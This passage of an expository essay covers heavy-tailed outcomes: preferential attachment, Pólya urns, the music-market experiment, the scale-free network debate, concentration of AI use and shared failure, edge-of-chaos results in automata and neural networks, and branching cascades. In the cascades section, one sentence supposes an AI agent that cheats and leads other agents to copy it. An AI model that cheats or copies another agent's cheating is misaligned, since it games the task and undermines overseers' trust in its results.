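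The very first item is larger still. *Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (Dodds, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2016) shows that it exceeds the size the power law implies by a factor of roughly 1/n. The second item appears, on average, only after about 1/n units, and the first item collects every unit until then. If one unit in a thousand starts a new item, the first item ends up about a thousand times larger than the power law implies. Simon's formula leaves this out because a single item has no weight in an infinite population.

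### From plant genera to web pages

Simon generalised a model that the statistician Udny Yule published in 1925 to explain why a few genera of plants contain so many species. Suppose that species multiply at rate g within each genus and genera multiply at rate h. Young genera then outnumber old ones, and the fraction older than t is e^(−ht). The calculation is the same as for growth that stops at a random time, with the ages of genera in place of the stopping times, so the tail exponent is h/g.

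Yule also solved a version of the model that includes chance. Among genera of the same age, sizes have only an exponential tail, so the overall heavy tail comes from mixing old genera with young ones.

Simon's model has the same structure if we measure time by the logarithm of T. The number of items then grows at rate 1 and each item grows at rate 1 − n, so the exponent is again 1/(1 − n). New items in Simon's model appear in proportion to the total number of units, which keeps the exponent above 1, whereas new genera in Yule's model appear in proportion to the number of genera, so the exponent can be lower. Simkin and Roychowdhury put the exponent for the original plant data at about 0.5, which is possible in Yule's model but not in Simon's with a constant n.

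In 1976 Derek de Solla Price applied the idea to scientific citations and called it cumulative advantage. A new paper has no citations, so under strict proportionality nobody would ever cite it. Price therefore made a paper's chance of being cited proportional to its citations plus one. *Socio-economic inequalities* (Chatterjee, 2014) works through a version in which the tail exponent is 1 + 1/m, where m is the mean number of citations per paper. For m = 10, the exponent is 1.1.

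Replacing Price's "plus one" with "plus c" changes the exponent to 1 + c/m. The constant c represents the attention a paper gets regardless of its popularity, and a larger c makes the tail thinner.

The name "preferential attachment" comes from a 1999 paper by the physicists Barabási and Albert, *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*, which presents a related model. Each new node in the network links to m existing nodes, chosen with probability proportional to the number of links they already have. A node's number of links grows with the square root of time, and the tail exponent is 2 for any m.

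Barabási and Albert also removed each ingredient in turn. When new nodes linked to existing ones at random, the tail became exponential. When the network stopped gaining nodes but kept gaining links, every node eventually had a link to every other.

Barabási and Albert's data only partly fit the basic model. The converted exponents were about 1.1 for web pages, 1.3 for film actors who had worked together, 2 for scientific citations and 3 for the power grid of the western United States. They suggested variants of the model that produce other exponents, but if a mechanism can be adjusted to fit any exponent, fitting a particular one is only weak evidence for it.

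Dodds and colleagues tested the first-mover effect on Barabási and Albert's 1999 paper. The pattern of citations among 692 papers with "scale-free networks" in their titles implied that n was 0.11, with a standard error of 0.09. The 1999 paper had 9.78 times as many citations as that pattern predicted for the top paper, which implies an n of about 0.10. The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems because the first is so imprecise. A founding paper also attracts citations for other reasons.

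Preferential attachment can occur without newcomers knowing which nodes are popular. *Local network growth* (Vazquez, 2026) describes a rule in which a newcomer picks a node at random and links to one of its neighbours. A node with many links is a neighbour of many others, so newcomers link to it more often.

Copying citations has the same effect. Krapivsky and Redner's *Organization of Growing Random Networks* models a writer who picks a paper at random and cites either that paper or, with probability r, the paper that it cites. Copying is more likely to lead to a paper that many others already cite. The tail exponent is 1/r, so a 90% copying rate gives an exponent of 1.11, the same as Simon's model with n = 0.1.

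### How early luck fixes final shares

Andrei Markov studied the simplest competition of this kind in 1907. Eggenberger and Pólya reinvented it in 1923, and it is now known as the Pólya urn. An urn starts with one white ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another of the same colour, and repeats.

After one draw, the urn is equally likely to hold two white balls and one black or one white and two black. After two draws, it holds three white and one black, two of each, or one white and three black, each with probability 1/3. After any number of draws, every possible composition is equally likely. In each run, the share of white balls settles toward a value that can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

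The early draws largely determine the final shares. If eight of the first ten draws are white, white ends up with the majority in about 97% of runs, even though the urn started with equal numbers of each colour. Early draws matter much less in an urn that starts with 100 balls of each colour, where white's final share is within 7 percentage points of one half in about 95% of runs.

When any two items in Simon's model grow, each new unit goes to one or the other with probability proportional to its current size, as in a Pólya urn. The larger item gains more units on average, but its expected share of their combined size stays constant, so the phrase "the rich get richer" is slightly misleading. Proportional attachment preserves a lead gained through early luck, but attachment must be stronger than proportional to turn a small lead into dominance.

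### Weaker and stronger attachment

Suppose an item's chance of gaining the next unit is proportional to k^β, where k is its size and β is the attachment exponent. Its percentage growth rate is then proportional to k^(β−1). When β is 1, all items grow by the same percentage on average. When β is below 1, large items grow by a smaller percentage than small ones, and when β is above 1, they grow by a larger percentage.

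In *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks*, Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz solved this model for a network in which each new item links to one earlier item. Their equations give the following sizes, measured in links, for the largest of a million items.

| Attachment exponent β | Tail | Largest of a million items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (size has no effect) | exponential | about 20 |
| 0.5 | stretched exponential | about 50 |
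| 0.8 | stretched exponential | about 170 |
| 1 | power law with exponent 2 | about 1,400 |
| above 1 | no stable tail | eventually nearly all links |

A power law appears only when attachment is proportional to size, at least for large items. Reducing β from 1 to 0.8 makes the largest item about eight times smaller. When β is above 2, there is some chance that every newcomer links only to the first item. This chance is about 27% when β is 3, calculated from the formula that Krapivsky and colleagues give.

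The size of the largest items also depends on how readily the smallest ones attract links. Krapivsky and Redner keep attachment proportional to an item's number of links, except for items with a single link. If those items attract new links at half the proportional rate, the tail exponent falls from 2 to about 1.6. If they attract links at twice that rate, it rises to about 2.6.

Recovering β from a finished distribution is hard. In a set of 783,339 scientific papers, the most cited had 8,904 citations. Krapivsky and colleagues could account for that number either with attachment somewhat weaker than proportional or with a power law with a tail exponent of 1.5.

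### Measuring attachment as it happens

A better method is to measure growth directly. Kunegis, Blattner and Moser did this in *Preferential Attachment in Online Networks* (2013), using 47 online networks in which every link was dated. They counted each item's links when the network had 75% of its final links, then estimated how the number it gained later depended on that count.

The estimated β was below 1 in 70% of the networks and above 1 in the other 30%. None was exactly 1, but estimates of a continuous quantity almost never are. The consistency within each type of network is more informative. β was below 1 in all the networks in which people rate films, songs or products, and in the networks of messages, tags and friendships. It was above 1 in networks of repeated interaction, such as listening to songs, and in edits to every Wikipedia in the sample.

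One possible reason is that most rating sites let each person rate an item only once, so a popular film runs out of new raters, whereas a listener can play a favourite song every day. But people can also send each other any number of messages, and the message networks were still below 1, so this can't be the whole explanation.

If β stays above 1, one item should eventually take nearly everything. Kunegis and colleagues note that such networks can show a power law for a long time before that happens. A snapshot with a power-law tail may therefore come from a stable process or from the early stage of a takeover by one item.

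These measurements cannot separate the effect of popularity from the effect of quality. A good song would attract listeners both early and late even if none of them knew what others had chosen, so its past success would predict its future success without causing it.

### The music-market experiment

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) separated the two by running the same market several times. They built a website where visitors could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. They ran two experiments, with 7,149 and 7,192 participants.

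In each experiment, 20% of participants saw only the names of the bands and songs, and the choices of this independent group served as the measure of quality. The experimenters randomly assigned everyone else to eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they also saw how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in every world, so any large difference between worlds had to come from chance and social influence.

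The first experiment showed the songs in a grid, in a random order for each participant. The second listed them in one column, and in the eight worlds the most downloaded song came first.

In both experiments, Salganik and colleagues found that success was more unequal in each of the eight worlds than in the independent group. It was also less predictable, since the same song's market share differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger in the second experiment. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

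These results support the urn model's account of early luck. They don't establish a power law, and 48 songs are too few to test for one. *Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market* (2009) reports that the top song took about 15% of downloads in three worlds and about 5% in another. Equal success would have given each song 2%.

The second experiment also changed two things at once, because popular songs had both higher counts and better positions. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) reviews later attempts to separate their effects. In one, by Hogg and Lerman, position had twice the effect of social influence. Another found no effect of social influence, but it offered only ten songs, few enough for people to try them all.

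*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, inverted the songs' displayed popularity, so that the least downloaded appeared to be the most downloaded. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The displayed ranking clearly caused this, because it ran against what earlier listeners had preferred.

A site's designer can weaken the effect of early luck, though, by choosing what to put at the top of the page. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) argues that a market that ranks songs by quality remains largely predictable even when people see what others chose.

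### Are scale-free networks rare?

A network is scale-free if the number of links per node follows a power law. After 1999, many researchers treated such networks as nearly universal and often took the power law as evidence of preferential attachment.

Broido and Clauset (2018), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, looked for power laws in the degree distributions of 927 network data sets, more than half of them biological. They fitted a power law to the upper part of each distribution, tested whether the fit was plausible and compared it with alternatives such as the lognormal. The strongest evidence of a power law appeared in 4% of the data sets. Another standard, the weakest, was met by 52% and required only that no alternative fitted better in at least half of the graphs derived from a data set.

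The strongest standard required, among other things, a tail exponent between 1 and 2 in at least 90% of a data set's graphs. Barabási and Albert's model has an exponent of exactly 2, the upper limit of that range, so a network grown by their rule could easily fail the standard.

Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, object to the definition. Broido and Clauset looked for a pure power law above some minimum size, but even preferential attachment does not produce one. Voitalov and colleagues allow

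P(X > x) = ℓ(x) · x^(−a),

where ℓ is any function that changes very slowly at large sizes, such as a logarithm. They applied three estimators to 115 networks and counted a network as a power law if all three put the tail exponent below 4. By this standard, 49% of the undirected networks qualified.

Voitalov and colleagues also argue that no statistical test can determine whether a finite data set comes from such a distribution. The power law may begin only beyond the largest observation, and a distribution that looks like a power law within the data may fall off faster beyond it. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) instead uses a method from the physics of critical points to compare networks with smaller samples of their own nodes. It finds that many networks change with size as expected for a truncated power law.

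Much of the gap between 4% and 49% therefore comes from different definitions, and some comes from the choice of networks. Both sides accept that links are usually distributed very unequally, and Broido and Clauset describe most of their distributions as heavy-tailed. They also point out that several other mechanisms produce power laws. A power law in a network is therefore only weak evidence for preferential attachment. Because attachment is often not proportional to the number of links a node already has, the lack of a pure power law is also only weak evidence against it.

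### Does AI use concentrate in this way?

People have good reasons to choose an AI model that many others already use. It is likely to have more tutorials and compatible software, and more of their colleagues are likely to know its faults. Copying could also favor popular models. If developers looked for adapted models that work well and built on the same base models, each base model would gain adaptations in proportion to the number it already has, even if nobody consulted a popularity ranking.

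But items in Simon's model never shrink, whereas users of AI can leave when a better model appears. Use could also become concentrated because some models are better, without any preferential attachment. A list of downloads on one day can show how concentrated use is, but not why. To find the cause, researchers would need dated records of adoption like those that Kunegis and colleagues used, and ideally an experiment that varied how popular each model appeared to be. In cloud computing, a few companies supply most of the capacity. That is too few to fit a tail, so their market shares are more useful than an exponent.

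### From concentration to shared failure

Concentrated use becomes dangerous when many users depend on something with the same flaw, because they then fail together.

Suppose each flaw affects one provider and harms all its users equally. If every provider is equally likely to have a flaw, the harm from a flaw has the same distribution as the number of users per provider. A tail exponent of 1.11 for users then gives the same exponent for harm.

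Providers of different sizes probably don't fail equally often. Attackers may prefer large targets, but large providers can afford better security. If the failure rate is proportional to size raised to the power c, the tail exponent for harm becomes a − c. If attackers choose targets in proportion to their number of users, c is 1 and the exponent falls from 1.11 to 0.11. If a provider with a hundred times as many users fails a tenth as often, c is −0.5 and the exponent rises to 1.61. The relation between size and failure rate can therefore affect the tail of harm as much as concentration does.

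The case for having a few well-secured providers is that each user is safer with them. Ten equal providers might each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, while a single provider that spends more on security might have a 0.1% chance. On average, 1% of users would suffer a failure each year with the ten providers, and 0.1% with the single one. If harm adds up across users, the expected harm is ten times lower with the single provider.

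The comparison changes for failures that affect at least half of all users in the same year. The single provider causes one about once in 1,000 years. With the ten providers, at least five must fail in the same year, which happens about once in 41 million years if they fail independently.

Which arrangement is safer depends on how harm grows with the share of users who fail together. If harm is proportional to the square of that share, the two are about equally harmful. If it is proportional to the cube, the ten providers cause about one-eighth as much harm. Harm could grow this steeply when users of a failed system normally rely on others to take over their work. A hospital can send patients elsewhere if its systems fail, but not if the systems at every nearby hospital have failed too.

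The advantage of ten providers also depends on their independence. If all ten run on the same cloud service or use the same software library, and that shared part has a 0.1% chance of failing each year, the whole system will fail as often as it would with one provider. Users will still face the higher risk of ordinary failures. Models adapted from the same base model can likewise share its flaws, so counting brands or models may greatly overstate diversity.

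Central control also allows faster repairs, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can correct a flaw for all users at once. When thousands of organisations run their own copies, some will update late or never. But a faulty update also reaches everyone at once under central control, unless the company releases it in stages.

The case for a few secure providers is strong for everyday failures but much weaker for catastrophes. There it depends on the largest provider's chance of failure being extremely small, and a record of ordinary incidents provides little evidence about a failure that has never happened.

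## The edge of chaos: three meanings and what each supports

The edge of chaos, the remaining process in the 2022 post, is harder to assess than multiplication or preferential attachment because the phrase has three meanings. It can refer to a region among simple computing rules where some researchers expected to find the most capable rules, a boundary near which deep neural networks are easiest to train, or a rule of thumb for choosing research problems.

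The post uses the edge of chaos as a rule of thumb. One of its examples is devising a metric to bring some order to a confused field. This is an analogy, since the post gives no measure of how chaotic a field is and derives no distribution of returns. Even if problems between order and chaos had the highest average returns, those returns would not necessarily have a heavier tail. For example, doubling every return doubles the mean but leaves the tail exponent unchanged.

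Both technical meanings concern how disturbances spread. *Dynamical criticality* (Roli, Villani and colleagues, 2015) calls a system ordered if small disturbances die out and chaotic if they spread through the whole system. At the boundary, a disturbance keeps about the same size on average for a long time.

Random Boolean networks, which biologists use as models of gene regulation, have a boundary that is easy to calculate. Each node is on or off, and its next state depends on K other nodes through a table. Each entry in the table is "on" with probability p, independently of the others. If one input flips, a different entry applies, and the two entries differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Each node is an input to K others on average, so one flip causes an average of

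2p(1 − p)K

flips at the next step. This is the network's branching ratio, the average number of further events that one event directly triggers. The boundary is where it equals 1. When p is 1/2, networks with one input per node are ordered, networks with three are chaotic, and the boundary is at two.

### Langton's parameter

Cellular automata are even simpler, and the post cites them as an example of the edge of chaos. In the basic version, a row of cells, each 0 or 1, changes in steps according to one fixed rule. A cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its nearest neighbours. With one neighbour on each side, there are eight possible combinations of states, and the rule is a table that assigns 0 or 1 to each. One such rule gives every cell the majority value among itself and its two neighbours.

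*Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* (Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield, 1993) reviews the physicist Stephen Wolfram's attempt to sort these rules into four classes. Rules in the first class always lead to the same fixed pattern. Those in the second lead to fixed or repeating patterns that depend on the starting row. Those in the third produce apparently random behaviour, and those in the fourth produce complex local structures that can persist for a long time. Wolfram never defined the fourth class precisely.

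Christopher Langton looked for a number that would predict a rule's behaviour. For cells with two states, his parameter λ is the fraction of entries in the rule table that are 1. When λ is 0, every cell becomes 0 at the first step. Langton sampled many rules and found that, as λ rose, typical behaviour went from fixed to periodic, then complex, then chaotic. Swapping 0s and 1s turns a rule with a low λ into one with a high λ, so with two states the sequence reverses above λ = 1/2 and there are two critical values.

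Langton expected complex computation near the critical values because a computer has to store information and move it around. Under an ordered rule, changes die out before they can affect distant cells, while a chaotic rule scrambles stored information. Near a critical value, patterns last longer and distant cells can influence one another.

The Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton that can in principle carry out any computation, seems to fit. Its rule table has 512 entries, of which 140 are 1, so λ is about 0.27, close to a critical value. But as Langton acknowledged, such examples don't establish a general relationship. Rules with the same λ can behave very differently, so λ describes how rules behave on average better than it describes any particular rule.

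### Packard's experiment and its repetition

In 1988 Norman Packard tested the hypothesis with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. He used rules based on each cell and its three neighbours on either side. Such a rule has 128 table entries, so there are more than 10^38 possible rules. A successful rule would turn the whole row to 1s if it started with more 1s than 0s, and to 0s otherwise. This is hard because each cell's next state depends on only seven cells, while the correct answer depends on the entire row.

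Packard first measured how fast small differences spread under randomly chosen rules and placed the critical regions around λ = 0.25 and λ = 0.80. He then let the rules evolve for 100 generations. The final rules clustered near those two regions, and he concluded that evolution favours the edge of chaos when a task requires complex computation.

In *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*, Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber repeated the experiment with 30 runs of their own genetic algorithm. Each run began with 100 rules spread evenly over all values of λ. In every generation, each rule ran on 300 random rows of 149 cells for about 320 steps, and its score was the average share of cells that ended in the correct state. The algorithm kept the 50 best rules and made 50 new ones by combining pairs of rules and changing a few entries at random.

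In Packard's experiment, about 66% of the final rules lay in or near the critical regions. In the repetition, only 5 of 3,000 did. The rest lay closer to the middle, with peaks at about 0.43 and 0.57.

Mitchell and colleagues explain why good rules for this task should have a λ near 1/2. Suppose λ is 0.25 and a random row is 51% 1s. All neighbourhoods are about equally common, so after one step only about a quarter of the cells are 1. A rule that solved the task would turn this new row to 0s, which is the wrong answer for the original row. When λ is too high, rows with slightly more 0s than 1s go wrong in the same way. The best rule known to them, which Gacs, Kurdyumov and Levin had devised for other purposes, has a λ of exactly 1/2 and scores about 0.98, while no evolved rule scored above 0.95.

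Random changes also push rules toward the middle, because far more tables have about half 1s than have about a quarter. If every entry is random, λ lies between 0.41 and 0.59 about 95% of the time. The dip between the two peaks arises because most successful runs produced rules that expanded large blocks of either 1s or 0s, and such rules make fewer errors when λ is slightly to one side of 1/2.

Mitchell and colleagues could not determine why Packard got a different result. They suspected that his algorithm's higher mutation rate and regular injections of new random rules had kept the population from converging on better rules. Their argument about λ matters more than the failed replication, because it shows that the values of λ that work depend on the task, and that this task could not provide good evidence for the hypothesis even if Packard's result could be replicated.

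The experiments with cellular automata did not disprove every link between computation and the edge of chaos. Roli and colleagues describe later work on random Boolean networks in which critical networks struck the best balance between storing and transferring information. But neither that finding nor the earlier experiments imply that a system's useful outputs, or the harms it causes, are heavy-tailed.

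### How disturbances grow in a neural network

A deep neural network passes an input through successive layers. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by adjustable weights, sums the results, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a function such as tanh, which flattens out for large values. Before training, the weights are random.

Suppose two inputs differ slightly. If each weight has mean zero and variance v/N, where N is the number of neurons in a layer, each layer multiplies the squared difference between the two signals by about v. This holds while the signals are small, because tanh is then close to a straight line with a slope of 1. Without biases, the boundary between order and chaos is therefore at v = 1. Random biases move the boundary, for example to about v = 1.76 in the networks studied in *Towards quantifying information flows* (2021).

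A small departure from the boundary matters more in a deeper network, because the growth factors multiply.

| Growth of a difference per layer | After 10 layers | After 100 layers | After 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | 10^−46 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.01 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 21,000 |
| 1.10 | 2.6 | 14,000 | 10^41 |

The largest numbers in the table are what we would get if growth never stopped, but in a real network tanh limits every output to between −1 and 1. A deep network in the ordered case produces nearly the same output for pictures of a cat and a dog, while one in the chaotic case can produce unrelated outputs for two almost identical pictures of a cat.

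Training adjusts the weights using gradients, which measure how much a change in each weight would alter the error. Computing them raises a related problem, because it requires multiplying similar factors backwards through the layers. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) showed in *Deep Information Propagation* that gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. Random networks can be trained only if information can travel through them, so very deep ones must start close to the boundary between the two phases. Schoenholz and colleagues also found that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, destroys the critical point and limits the depth of trainable networks.

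However, some studies found that starting near the boundary does not guarantee good performance on new data, as *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes. The theory also describes very wide networks, and *Opening the Black Box* (2024) points out that a real network's critical point differs from the predicted one.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

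Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains*, found near-critical behaviour in untrained networks. They sent random inputs through networks of 3,000 layers and recorded how long the signal stayed stronger than the input. They call each such stretch an avalanche and measure its size by adding up the excess strength over the layers. Avalanche sizes followed a power law over more than three orders of magnitude. The tail exponent was 0.34 for size and 0.53 for duration when extrapolated to very wide networks.

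The plots by Ghavasieh and colleagues show straight lines partly because, for each network width, they chose the weight variance that made the distributions straightest. A better test is the relation between size and duration. At a critical point, average size should grow as a power of duration, and that power should equal the ratio of the two tail exponents. For the widest networks, the predicted power was 1.59 and the measured power was 1.53.

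They also trained networks of 300 layers to recognise handwritten digits. Training succeeded in roughly the region where signal strength was most sensitive to changes in the weights. Most of the edge of chaos lay outside that region, because larger biases made networks hard to train even exactly on the boundary. Ghavasieh and colleagues do not expect networks to stay near criticality after training.

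Trained image classifiers seem to lie on the chaotic side. Vock and Meisel (2025), in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, measured the Lyapunov exponent of 80 of them. This exponent is the average logarithm of the factor by which small differences grow per layer, and it is negative for order, zero at the boundary and positive for chaos. All 80 classifiers had positive exponents, but the more accurate ones were closer to zero. Closeness to the boundary explained 32–50% of the variance in accuracy, compared with 7–20% for network size. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models that apply the same attention operation repeatedly. The successful ones had a maximum exponent of about 0.1, so small differences in the most sensitive direction grew by about 10% per step.

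The correlation among published models does not show that being near the boundary helps, because a better training method could both raise accuracy and move a network toward the boundary. To test the effect directly, Vock and Meisel (2025) trained networks on handwritten digits with a penalty for moving away from the boundary, and accuracy improved. In *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, Vock and Meisel (2026) instead weakened the inputs of active neurons and strengthened those of inactive ones. This method also kept the networks near the boundary, but accuracy fell as its strength increased. Ordinary training gave the highest accuracy in that experiment, even though it pushed the networks into the chaotic regime. The method of reaching the boundary evidently matters, and being near the boundary does not guarantee better results.

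Ren and Feng (2026), in *Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that trained networks were on the ordered side of the edge of chaos. They trained LSTMs, which process text one word or word fragment at a time, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The networks had 8 to 128 hidden units, and they trained each size from 28 random starting points. The branching ratio of the smallest networks rose during training to about 0.9. Larger networks had lower ratios and stayed subcritical, yet most networks of all sizes reached an accuracy of about 87%, so this task did not require near-critical dynamics.

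These results conflict less than they appear to. Ghavasieh and colleagues studied untrained networks with carefully chosen weights, while Ren and Feng studied trained ones. The measures also differ. Vock and Meisel's exponent describes the disturbance that grows most, whereas Ren and Feng's branching ratio describes how long typical activity persists. A network can strongly amplify one unusual disturbance while most of its activity fades.

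Amplification doesn't necessarily compound from layer to layer, either. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) found that training made each layer of the small Pythia language models stretch disturbances more. But the directions that consecutive layers stretched became less aligned, so when one layer strongly amplified a disturbance, the next was less likely to do the same.

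Avalanches with a power-law distribution are weak evidence of a critical point. In Ren and Feng's smallest networks, the exponent changed substantially with the threshold for counting a unit as active. They also show that a mixture of subcritical processes can look scale-free. If each review has its own branching ratio below 1, averaging over reviews can produce an approximate power law, much as mixing old and young genera does in Yule's model. *A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis* (2026) describes a memory-based mechanism that could also give the brain's avalanches a power-law distribution without a critical point.

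### Unpredictable outcomes of ordinary size

Chaos makes outcomes hard to predict, but it doesn't make their sizes heavy-tailed. A standard example of chaos is repeatedly replacing a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). If two starting values differ by one part in ten billion, the difference doubles on average at each step, and after about 33 steps the values bear little relation to each other. Yet no value exceeds 1, and the long-run average is 1/2, so the largest possible outcome is only twice the average.

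*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) points out that growing differences alone are not enough for chaos. Two unequal bank balances that earn the same interest rate also drift apart, but in a completely predictable way. In the usual definition, a chaotic system's states stay within a limited range and never settle into a repeating cycle. The limited range rules out a heavy tail in the states themselves.

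Language models can be this sensitive to small changes and still produce outputs of ordinary size. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, made tiny changes to the internal representation of a prompt in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. The model always selected the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), so chance played no role. The original and altered runs usually produced identical text at first, but once they selected different tokens, the texts quickly diverged. The divergence came in jumps, so the smooth exponential curve of textbook chaos fitted poorly.

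Jaca and colleagues found that the network's attention and feed-forward blocks amplified disturbances, while normalization, which rescales the signals, counteracted this growth. In the middle layers, the size of a disturbance followed a power law in its initial size. This kind of power law is unrelated to heavy tails. Its exponent was 0.993, so doubling a disturbance's initial size roughly doubled its later size.

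Heavy tails can also arise without this sensitivity. In the earlier example of firms that double or halve each year, two firms that start 1% apart and have the same luck are still 1% apart after 20 years. The inequality across the group therefore does not come from small initial differences growing over time.

Growing disturbances could produce a heavy tail if their final sizes mattered and their growth stopped at random times, by the same calculation as for a harm that grows until someone contains it. A system at the critical point produces a heavy tail more directly. Roli and colleagues explain that responses to disturbances follow a power law there, but have a typical size when the system is far from it. Deep in the chaotic regime, a disturbance usually spreads through most of the system, so the system's size determines the typical size of the response.

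### Network activity is not harm

Even if avalanche sizes inside a network were confirmed to follow a power law, that would not tell us how the harm from using the network is distributed. Avalanche size is a sum of signal strengths over layers, while harm might be measured in money lost or people injured. We would also need to know how harm depends on avalanche size.

Ghavasieh and colleagues measured a tail exponent of 0.34, which would give an infinite mean if the power law had no cutoff. Harm would have the same exponent if it were proportional to avalanche size, but an exponent three times as large, about 1, if it grew only with the cube root of avalanche size.

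The networks that Ghavasieh and colleagues trained could only sort images into a few categories, and a misread digit is usually a small problem. It could be expensive if the digit were part of a payment that nobody checked. A network with strongly subcritical activity could also do great damage if it controlled many payments. The size of the loss would depend on how much money was at stake and how long people took to notice the error, even if the activity inside the network were the same.

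## Cascades near a critical point and jumps across a threshold

The branching ratio m also describes events that do harm directly. A power line that fails can overload its neighbours, a bank that defaults can bankrupt its creditors, and an AI agent that cheats can lead other agents to copy it. Here m is the average number of further failures that one failure directly triggers. A cascade is a first failure and all the failures that follow from it.

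### How large a cascade grows

In the simplest model, each event independently triggers a random number of others, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean m. This distribution arises when an event has many opportunities to trigger others, each with a small probability of success. The first event triggers m others on average, those trigger m², and so on. When m is below 1, the mean size of a cascade is therefore 1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m).

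To find the whole distribution, imagine the events waiting in a queue. Each step takes one event out and adds the events it triggers, and the cascade ends when the queue is empty. A cascade of n events therefore takes n steps, and its events trigger exactly n − 1 others between them. When m is 1, the chance that n events trigger exactly n − 1 others is about 1/√(2πn). In most of those cases, though, the queue would have emptied before step n. If we arrange the n events in a circle, only one of the n possible starting points keeps the queue occupied until the last step. The chance of exactly n events is therefore about 1/(n√(2πn)), and summing over all larger sizes gives

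P(at least n events) ≈ √(2/(πn)).

These cascade sizes follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1/2, so their mean is infinite. About 0.8% of cascades have at least 10,000 events, while half have only one or two.

When m differs from 1, the chance of exactly n events is multiplied by a factor of about e^(−n(m − 1 − ln m)). This produces a cutoff near n = 1/(m − 1 − ln m), which is roughly 2/(1 − m)² when m is close to 1. Halving the distance to the critical point therefore quadruples the cutoff.

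| Branching ratio m | Median size | Mean size | Cutoff | At least 100 events | At least 10,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | effectively never | effectively never |
| 0.9 | 2 | 10 | 190 | 1.7% | effectively never |
| 0.99 | 2 | 100 | 20,000 | 7% | 0.17% |
| 1 | 2 | infinite | none | 8% | 0.8% |
| 1.1 | 3 | infinite | 210, for cascades that end | 19% | 18% |

The median barely changes between 0.9 and 1.1, so typical cascades give almost no sign of how close a system is to the critical point.

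When m is above 1, some cascades never die out. A cascade dies out only if every branch that starts from the first event does. The chance q that a cascade continues forever satisfies q = 1 − e^(−mq), which gives about 18% when m is 1.1. In a finite population where each member can fail only once and failures spread between random members, the same equation gives the share of the population that a large cascade reaches. With m at 1.1 and a population of a million, about 82% of cascades would end within a few hundred failures, and the other 18% would each reach about 176,000 members. Almost no cascades would fall between these sizes, so the distribution would not be a power law.

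The structure of a network also affects m. Suppose half the members have two links and half have ten. The average is six, but a link is five times as likely to lead to a ten-link member as to a two-link one. A member that a failure reaches through one link therefore has 7.7 other links on average, compared with five if every member had six. If each link transmits a failure 15% of the time, m is 1.15 in the unequal network and 0.75 in the equal one. Preferential attachment can therefore push a network past the critical point without any change in how easily failures spread between two members.

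### Why m might be close to 1

A subcritical system's cutoff exceeds 10,000 events only if m is above about 0.986. A value that close to 1 would be a coincidence unless something pushes m toward 1 or the power law has another source.

One possible source is variation in m. If m varies between cascades and is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the chance of at least n events is about 1/(2n). The share of cascades with m close enough to 1 to reach size n is proportional to 1/√n, and so is the chance that one of these cascades reaches that size. Multiplying the two gives a power law with a tail exponent of 1, even though nothing tunes the system to the critical point. Ren and Feng's mixture of subcritical neural networks looked scale-free for a similar reason.

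Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed in 1987 that some systems move to the critical point on their own, a process they called self-organized criticality. In their model, grains of sand land one at a time on random sites of a square grid. A site with four grains topples and sends one grain to each of its four neighbours, which may then topple too. Grains that cross the edge leave the pile, and the next grain lands only after all toppling has stopped.

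While the pile is shallow, avalanches are small and few grains reach the edge, so sand accumulates. As more sites come within one grain of toppling, avalanches travel farther and carry more sand off the grid. The pile settles into a state in which, on average, one grain leaves for each grain that lands.

In that state the average avalanche must be large. Grains move in effectively random directions, so the number of moves a grain needs to reach the edge grows with the square of the grid's width. Each added grain causes about 350 topplings on average on a 100-by-100 grid, and about 35,000 on a 1,000-by-1,000 grid. More than half of the added grains cause none, so a minority of very large avalanches makes up most of the average.

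Simkin and Roychowdhury accept that the self-tuning may be new but regard the rest of the theory as an ordinary branching process. By their count, scientists have rediscovered branching processes at least six times since the mid-19th century.

The pile tunes itself only if sand arrives slowly enough for each avalanche to finish and leaves only at the edge. If a grain had a 1% chance of disappearing each time it moved, it would make at most 100 moves on average. Each toppling moves four grains, so there would be at most 25 topplings per added grain on average, however large the grid. Many real systems lose load in this way, as when a bank's capital absorbs part of a loss before it reaches the bank's creditors.

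### Designs that leave rare failures large

Jean Carlson and John Doyle offered a rival explanation in 1999, called highly optimized tolerance. One of their examples is a forest in which sparks fall more often in some places than in others. A planner with limited room for firebreaks puts them close together where sparks are common and far apart where sparks are rare. Most fires then stay small, but a spark in an unlikely place burns a large area.

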